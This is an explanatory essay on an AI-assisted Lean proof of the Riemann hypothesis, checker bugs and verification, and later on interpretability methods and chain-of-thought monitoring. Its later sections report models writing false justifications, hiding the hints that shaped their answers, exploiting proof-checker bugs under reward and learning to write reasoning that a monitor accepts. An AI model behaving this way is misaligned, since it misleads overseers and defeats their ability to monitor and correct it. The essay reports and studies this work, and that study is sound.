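On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It is about prime numbers, the whole numbers greater than 1 that only 1 and themselves divide evenly. Primes become rarer at a fairly steady rate, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657:

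|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate must be within about 1.1 million of the true number.

Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of primes up to x, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would allow errors that grow roughly like x^0.8, instead of x^0.5.

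Alpöge had worked on the problem for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense".

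At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, it would take more than 16 years to read 17 million lines, and far longer to understand them. Computers took about a day to check them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, had recently published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka gives the answers for this one:

- Is the statement the right one? The proof uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It fits on one line, and Alpöge didn't write it.
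- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt it on an isolated machine and got an identical file.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? A tool called comparator confirmed that it does, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several separately written kernels accepted it.

The definition was also older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit organisation that develops Lean jointly announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

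Proof checkers have had serious bugs. The release notes for a July version of Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug, with a bogus proof that Lean marked as checked.

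Such bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proof. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true gains nothing by fooling the checker, but if training rewards a model for every proof that passes, it rewards exploiting a bug as much as doing the mathematics. Lean's manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious code. Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to hit a different bug in each checker, but less well against a proof optimised to pass them all.

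The reviewers of the Riemann proof addressed this too. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also used two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on a plain export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Sutherland put the chance of anything strange at "approximately" zero. That is much stronger assurance than the Kepler referees could give after four years.

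### From 17 million lines to six pages

Much of the code turned out to be unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also said that the written version of more than 250,000 pages described in newspapers around the world was a joke.

On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others released two shorter versions, made with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) puts the compact one at about 76,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and the more readable one at about 300,000. Both prove the same results as the original, and the compact one passed independent checks. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the compact version in less than four weeks.

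The number of lines in a formal proof is not a good measure of its difficulty. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* describes how Claude turned it into 13 million lines of Lean. The code had to prove earlier theorems that Wiles could cite. At that ratio, about 100,000 lines per page, the original Riemann proof would be about 170 pages long. The ratio may differ, but even 17 million lines could contain an argument of ordinary length.

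Mathematicians have already worked out part of the argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps. The proof connects the primes with elliptic curves, which Wiles also used. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. We can see why this is useful with whole numbers. If a whole number is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it must be 0.

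On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains its main result. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if this sum always stays below a particular limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero with the wrong real part would eventually make the sum swing above that limit.

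Holtz doesn't prove the hardest part, which is that the sum stays below the limit. For that, readers still need the Lean proof, which uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. The chain gets longer as the primes get larger, and Claude worked out how long it had to be.

Two much longer explanations, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are meant to cover the whole proof. AI did much of the work on both, and people haven't yet fully reviewed either. So by early December mathematicians had an outline and a short account of one part, but no complete explanation that people had fully checked.

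That is still a lot of progress in two weeks, and it bears on whether machines' discoveries can be compressed into a form people can use. An earlier result also suggests that they can. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed its argument into half a page. A half-page summary for experts leaves out a great deal, but a mathematician can remember it and try the idea on another problem.

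Other researchers built on the Riemann proof without waiting for an explanation. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) appeared the same month. It lists the Lean code among its references and identifies the theorems by their names in the file. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The company's Lean code compiles but takes three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems.

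### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, with a paper and a Lean proof. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force can drive the fluid to infinite speed.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the paper and the code give different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

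If so, the problem is solved, but the checker has verified only the code. A mathematician who studies the paper may be learning a different argument that no computer has checked, which would leave the checked one unexplained. A formal proof can therefore give people unwarranted confidence in the text beside it. To prevent this, somebody has to match the two step by step, which requires understanding both.

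OpenAI took a different approach with the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe some of the forces between particles. Its predictions agree with experiments, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved this. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

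Hindustan Times pointed out that it was unclear how seriously to take the claim while the proof stayed secret. A kernel couldn't have replaced the committee entirely, because people are needed to judge whether the object a proof constructs deserves to be called Yang–Mills theory. That depends on the statement, not the steps. The other half of the problem, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

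### What mathematicians want from a proof

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but people couldn't understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers, all given before the real proof existed.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he personally wouldn't count an unreadable Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could break it up and study one piece at a time.

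Terence Tao of UCLA pointed out that solving a problem doesn't always bring conceptual clarity. His example was the four-colour theorem, which still has no conceptually clear proof fifty years after it was proved. He had hoped that solving the Riemann hypothesis would bring more clarity. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls him saying in March that mathematicians valued such problems partly because solving them seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Rubinstein's account suggests that Claude may have found such a connection. When the proof appeared, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory and how much used existing techniques.

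Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave two reasons why people might not understand a proof. Its author might have explained it badly, or it might be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. He thought that many mathematicians would try to work through a badly explained proof with AI's help, but that a proof too long to read in a lifetime would change their work less, because it would only make them more confident of something they already believed.

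The evidence so far suggests that the Riemann proof is badly explained. On 20 November it looked too long for anyone to get through in a lifetime, but five days later it was less than half a percent of its original length. This should make people cautious about assuming that humans can't understand a machine's proof because it is long, though there may be later proofs that no one manages to shorten.

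Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, expected AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. He described how patiently language models already teach him. The events of 2026 give this view some support. In July Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample. Alberto (2026) describes how Tao used a long conversation with a rival model, GPT-5.6, to work out why the counterexample works. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write up the Riemann proof, and Holtz used ChatGPT.

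But in each case, people did much of the explaining. Superinteressante describes Tao's idea that a proof has a "penumbra", the knowledge around it that never gets written down in full. Someone who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and so knows which steps of the final proof matter and which are routine. AI-written proofs tend to give readers little of this knowledge. Nobody can yet tell whether it is in the model but left out of the proof, or whether the model never had it in a form a person could use.

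Before the proof, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University had said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand. His answer was much the same after the announcement, when HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quoted him as saying that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him, "but I have to do the work". Buzzard called the situation ridiculous, with mathematicians knowing that "the proof is correct, but we just don't know what the proof is". He had earlier been relaxed about understanding that is spread between people, since a paper may have twenty authors who each understand only their own part, but at first there weren't even twenty people who each understood a part of the Riemann proof.

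Others objected to the way Alpöge had released it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. On the same day, his former student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis, which he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad called it credible, with no major gaps. Computers had checked all of Alpöge's proof but nobody fully understood it, while Masullo understood his own proof but nobody had fully checked it. Alpöge's is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, though Masullo's may explain more about why, if it turns out to be right.

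The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they enable people "to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". By that standard, a proof that nobody has read achieves very little until somebody explains it. Shing-Tung Yau told a Chinese newspaper that physicists, chemists and biologists often find a result first and work out the reasons slowly, and that mathematicians may now do the same, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*.

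### The case for reliability

Medicine shows that people can benefit from results they can't explain. Chemists at Bayer made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, and doctors prescribed it for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

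The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a general version of this attitude in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than anyone could follow. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. They named four kinds of evidence for reliability:

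- tests of the program against its mathematics and against measurements
- agreement between different models of the same thing
- the record of similar methods in the past
- the judgment of experts

Lean does well on all four. Several kernels give the same results, mathematicians have used the language for years, and experts have examined both its code and its logic. The kernel also checks every step of the particular proof, which Durán and Formanek don't require. This matters because a process that is usually right may still be wrong in a given case.

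For most AI systems, the only evidence of reliability is a record of past success. If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 mistakes in a million uses, and the limit holds only if the new cases resemble the tests.

A mathematical pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. The function li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x, and its estimate is too high for every x up to at least 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the actual number overtakes li(x) infinitely often. This probably first happens near 10³¹⁶, far beyond what a computer could check case by case. Mathematicians have also computed trillions of zeros of the zeta function, all with a real part of ½, and still want a proof that the pattern always holds.

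### Intellectual debt

In his 2019 essay *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for answers found before anyone can explain them. Like a loan, an unexplained answer is useful immediately, and it can be sensible to accept one. The drawbacks come later, and they grow as people accumulate more such answers and build on them.

If doctors know how two drugs work, they can often predict that taking both will be dangerous. If they don't, somebody has to test the combination, even if each drug passed its own trial. With 200 unexplained drugs, there are 19,900 pairs to test and more than 1.3 million sets of three.

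Unexplained systems can also affect one another. Zittrain recalls a used book about flies that Amazon listed for more than $1 million in 2011. Two booksellers used automatic pricing programs, one charging 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other charging 1.27059 times the first one's, so every full round raised the price by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1 million after 39 rounds. Each rule was reasonable by itself, and testing one program alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

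In mathematics this debt is unusually safe, because a true theorem stays true however many results depend on it, and no combination of true theorems produces a false one. People who use the Riemann hypothesis before they understand its proof therefore risk very little. They may miss ideas that would have helped them elsewhere, and if everyone moves on to the next machine-made result, the explanation may never come. Park fears this last outcome most. Park describes a proof as "a product" and understanding as "a capacity," and therefore argues that universities have to keep training people who can analyze proofs.

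Few other fields have a checker as strict as Lean. No program can verify a doctor's diagnosis or an economist's forecast the way Lean verifies a proof. Engineers can prove things about a mathematical model of a bridge, but the proof doesn't show that the real bridge is safe if the model leaves out the wind. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability to solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming. Strict checking may be part of the reason, since models learn fastest where a computer can score their answers.

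Software is probably the best candidate for proofs outside mathematics, but even there somebody has to specify what the program should do. Suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, which takes only a line or two. A complete requirement for a program that gives medical advice would be much harder to write, because people would first have to agree on what good advice is and then define it precisely enough for a kernel to check.

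## How far people can read the networks themselves

People who cannot strictly check an AI system's answer would at least like to know how the system reached it. An engineer who has a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to turn those numbers into an explanation.

### More concepts than units

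Looking at one unit at a time to see what makes it active mostly fails in language models, because one unit responds to many unrelated things and one concept involves many units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across several of them.

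Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a tiny network stores three concepts like this:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A researcher who watched only unit 1 would see it react to dogs, tax and rain, and could make no sense of it. But the concepts can still be recovered from the units together. To score a text for a concept, we multiply each unit's activation by the concept's entry for that unit in the table and add the results. A text about dogs scores 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, so if we ignore negative scores, only dogs remain.

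The scheme fails when a text is about dogs, tax and rain at once, because the activations then add up to zero, as they would for a text about none of them. Such texts are rare, so the failure does little harm. A network with thousands of units can store far more concepts than it has units, as long as only a few are present at a time.

### Probes

Nobody has the table for a real network, but a probe is a way to recover one row of it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a request is harmful. They record the model's activations for 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations, like the scores for AlphaZero's chess concepts. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the sum is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. If the probe also works on new requests, the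 model's activations contain information about harm.

A model may not use the information that researchers find in its activations. To find out, they have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on refusal. Other researchers had found a direction in a model's activations (a fixed pattern across its units) that went with refusing requests. Removing this pattern made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

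A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that somebody already had in mind.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the whole table without labels. Biologists have used the same tool to find binding sites in protein models. Parisini and colleagues give its two formulas, which in words are:

features = W × activations + b, with negative results set to zero

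rebuilt activations = features × D

Training adjusts the numbers in W, b and D, and D serves as the table. There are usually far more features than units. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly and for using many features at once. The second penalty pushes it to describe each text with a few features.

For the tiny network, a good autoencoder could use the rows of the table for both W and D, with b at zero. A text about dogs then gives the features (1, 0, 0), which rebuild the activations exactly. A text about both dogs and tax has the activations (0.5, 0.87) and gives the features (0.5, 0.5, 0). These features pick out the right concepts but rebuild the activations at only half strength. Autoencoders for real networks also leave errors, and it is often hard to know what those errors contain.

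As with the protein models, a person or another language model then has to guess what each feature means.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features shows what is active but not how one thing leads to another. For that, Anthropic's researchers draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt contribute to the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. They build it in several steps:

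1. Train a replacement for part of the network. Instead of redescribing the activity at one point, as an autoencoder does, its features imitate the calculations that the original units carry out in each layer.
2. Run the prompt through both versions and add an error term wherever they differ, so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
3. Hold fixed the network's attention, which controls the earlier words it takes information from.
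4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
5. Remove the features and connections that contribute least, then label what is left and group it by hand.
6. Go back to the original network, suppress or add some of the features, and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 1 to the same feature. Multiplying activity by strength gives contributions of 2 and 3, so the input to "say Austin" is 5, and 40% of it comes from "Texas". The contributions add up this way once attention is fixed.

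In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model had used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

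### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has two routes that run side by side. This differs from the method children learn, which is to add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

One route estimates the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what is in effect an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

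Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the graph for this longer conversation still contained the two routes and no carrying.

The mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in training required its explanations to describe how it added. The method it described is a valid way to reach 95, so anyone who checked only the answer and the explanation would have found nothing wrong.

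The addition-table feature turned up in unexpected places, such as a list of academic references where the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the model could add 36 to 1959 and get 1995. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998.

The same study looked at how the model writes rhymes. When the researchers gave it a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Although the model writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied,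 either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed it.

Both results are encouraging for people trying to understand these networks. A reader can learn the model's method of addition in a minute, even though the method is unfamiliar and the model's own account of it was no help.

### How much the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Even there, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

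One source of loss is the replacement network, which only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for an 18-layer model on varied prompts, and it chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Error terms added for each prompt make the replacement match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret them.

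Fixing the attention also means the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the network moved it, and the reason is sometimes the interesting part.

The graphs are also large, and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Each graph explains only one token, so at an hour each, the graphs for a 200-token answer would take one person five working weeks, and most of them might not yield a clear picture. AI agents could do much of this work, but someone would have to trust or check them.

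The researchers say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed the part that mattered.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The tests included kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

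In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simpler methods didn't reliably improve it. Simple methods could also do about as well at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had looked promising. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar result for controlling what a model writes, where prompting and further training often work better than methods based on its internals.

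By December 2025 the team had gone further and moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The paper advises researchers to choose a task that can show whether they are making progress, and to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers there wanted to study a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, and adding a pattern to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

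Neel Nanda leads the DeepMind team and helped found the field. He told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is "probably dead".

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because researchers gave the probes labelled examples of what to look for. Autoencoders and attribution graphs are attractive mainly because they can turn up things nobody was looking for. Nobody would have trained a probe for "add something near 57". Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis will usually be the hardest part, and that it will get harder as models improve. Still, these tools should eventually find something useful, and in 2025 they had few practical successes.

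### Translating activity into words

Some of the most interesting methods of 2026 try to get from activations to ordinary language directly. Pierucci and colleagues describe two of them.

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse one, except that it uses words instead of features. One part turns a model's activations into a written description, and another part tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If it could rebuild 70% of the variation in them, for example, the other 30% would have been lost. This lets researchers measure how much of a model's internal state a piece of text conveys, which they could not do before.

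Even when the number is high, the description may not mean what it appears to mean. Because the two parts train together, they could develop a private code in which the word "Tuesday", say, stands for something unrelated to Tuesdays. A person could check for this by rewriting the description in other words with the same meaning. If the second part could no longer rebuild the activations, the information must have been in the wording rather than the meaning.

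The other method, the Jacobian lens, looks for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. It finds them using a Jacobian, a table of slopes, like those used in training, that show how much each output changes when an internal number moves a little. If strengthening a pattern raises the chance that "spider" will appear from 1% to 3%, the pattern presumably has something to do with spiders, even if the model hasn't mentioned them yet. Together, these patterns make up what the method's developers call J-space, the part of the model's activity that can affect what it reports in words.

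J-space is only part of a model's activity, so researchers can use the lens to estimate how much of that activity the model couldn't put into words. They can't get that estimate from a list of familiar features.

As Orgad and colleagues point out, most of these methods need access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies that own the strongest models usually keep private.

### Reading what the model writes

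Current language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reading these steps is much easier than studying the network itself, and it reveals something about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring these steps can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

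A reader can learn more from visible reasoning than from the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. The model wrote that account after it had the answer, but it writes visible reasoning before the answer and can use it as working memory. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so if a problem needs more steps than that allows, the network has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Someone who reads them sees part of the actual calculation.

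People who read a model's written reasoning don't see all of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside a model. It started from its target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that led to it.

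The low percentages may exaggerate the problem. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Similarly, if a student sees a neighbour's answer and then works out how to reach it, the written working is incomplete without any mention of the neighbour, but it may still show how the student became convinced.

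### Why visible reasoning is becoming less informative

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a paper that called visible reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026). The opportunity depends on models needing to write down their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reported in December 2026 that models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out any steps. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, the hardest mathematics problems models could solve this way would have taken a strong competition student about 6 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models' need for written steps as one of several properties that make them easy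 to monitor and are now weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The result concerns what models can do without writing out any steps. A model that can solve a problem this way may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, but readers can no longer assume that the written steps produced the answer, because the model could have reached it without them.

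An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the trend by comparing models at different stages of development. Models with better pretraining, as measured by perplexity, were better at silent reasoning. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means better prediction. Some changes to a network's design also improved silent reasoning. Later training, including training on text that other models wrote, could make models better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when asked to.

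Wang and colleagues caution that these are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that visible reasoning will become less useful as models grow more intelligent. This is hard to avoid, because the whole aim of pretraining is to make models better at predicting text. A developer who wanted to keep a model dependent on written steps might have to give up some of its ability.

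Design changes may have a more sudden effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before writing each token of reasoning, which leaves more of their computation out of the written text. TNW reports that after such news drew public criticism in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

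Training can also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, even if the model still needs to write it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts. The same can happen by accident if the reasoning leaks into the material that a grader sees. Even when graders see only the final answer, the same network writes both the answer and the reasoning, so habits learned for one can carry over to the other. The paper adds that rewards can also have this effect when they don't match what the developers wanted. Developers can avoid some of these mistakes, but better pretraining could still make written steps less necessary.

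### Concepts with no human counterpart

If reading what models write becomes less useful, people will have to rely more on reading their activations. In 2025 Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Meeting that goal depends on researchers being able to understand what they find inside the models.

Pierucci and colleagues doubt that people will be able to read everything in the networks. They suggest that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. These would be more foreign than what people usually mean by alien AI. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) uses the phrase mainly for systems whose origins and abilities are very different from ours. An AI system could have superhuman abilities, strange goals and startling ideas, and people might still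 understand all of them once somebody explained them.

They argue mathematically that such distinctions can exist. Any description is a finite string of symbols, and in principle we could put all finite strings in one endless list. But if a network's activations can vary continuously, no list could contain every way of dividing its states into two groups, so some of those divisions have no description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the number of states finite but still leaves far too many divisions to describe. A network of ten on-off units has 1,024 states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide them.

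The same argument would imply that a thermostat with a continuous dial has alien concepts, which nobody believes. Nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary, and the network doesn't use them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use any divisions that can't be described.

Their better argument is that researchers' methods favour familiar concepts. Interpretability studies keep finding concepts such as sentiment, truth, refusal and place, but probes can find only what people have labelled, and researchers usually judge an autoencoder by whether people can name its features. A model could contain many alien concepts and these methods would still produce much the same published results.

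Anthropic's traces of the addition routes and the planned rhymes come from the quarter of prompts where the method gave satisfying results. Any concept that people couldn't grasp would more likely be in the other three-quarters, or in the error terms.

There is still reason to expect language models to use mostly familiar concepts, because they learn from human writing, where human categories are among the most useful regularities. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used much the same features for "small", "opposite" and "large" in all three languages. A smaller model shared fewer features between languages. If this trend continues, larger models may have more general concepts without having stranger ones. There is less reason to expect familiar concepts in networks that learn from smells, touch or molecules,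 which human language has few words to describe.

### What evidence would settle it

Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation. Researchers can find the same pattern in different contexts, changing it affects the model consistently, and attempts to interpret it keep failing or contradicting one another. A pattern that appears in several separately trained models would be a stronger candidate, because it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

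These signs would still pick up many features that aren't alien. One feature may be a bundle of twenty ordinary ones that the autoencoder failed to separate, and a better autoencoder should split it into parts that people can name. Another may represent a concept that people haven't thought of yet.

Parisini and colleagues' test for missing concepts could help find this last kind. It looks for a feature that works against two concepts that normally oppose each other, as depth did for their flat-Earth traveller. They ran 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, and found significantly more contradiction on the round Earth (p = 0.005), but only when they gave more weight to the features that mattered for the task. The test doesn't show whether anyone could learn the missing concept.

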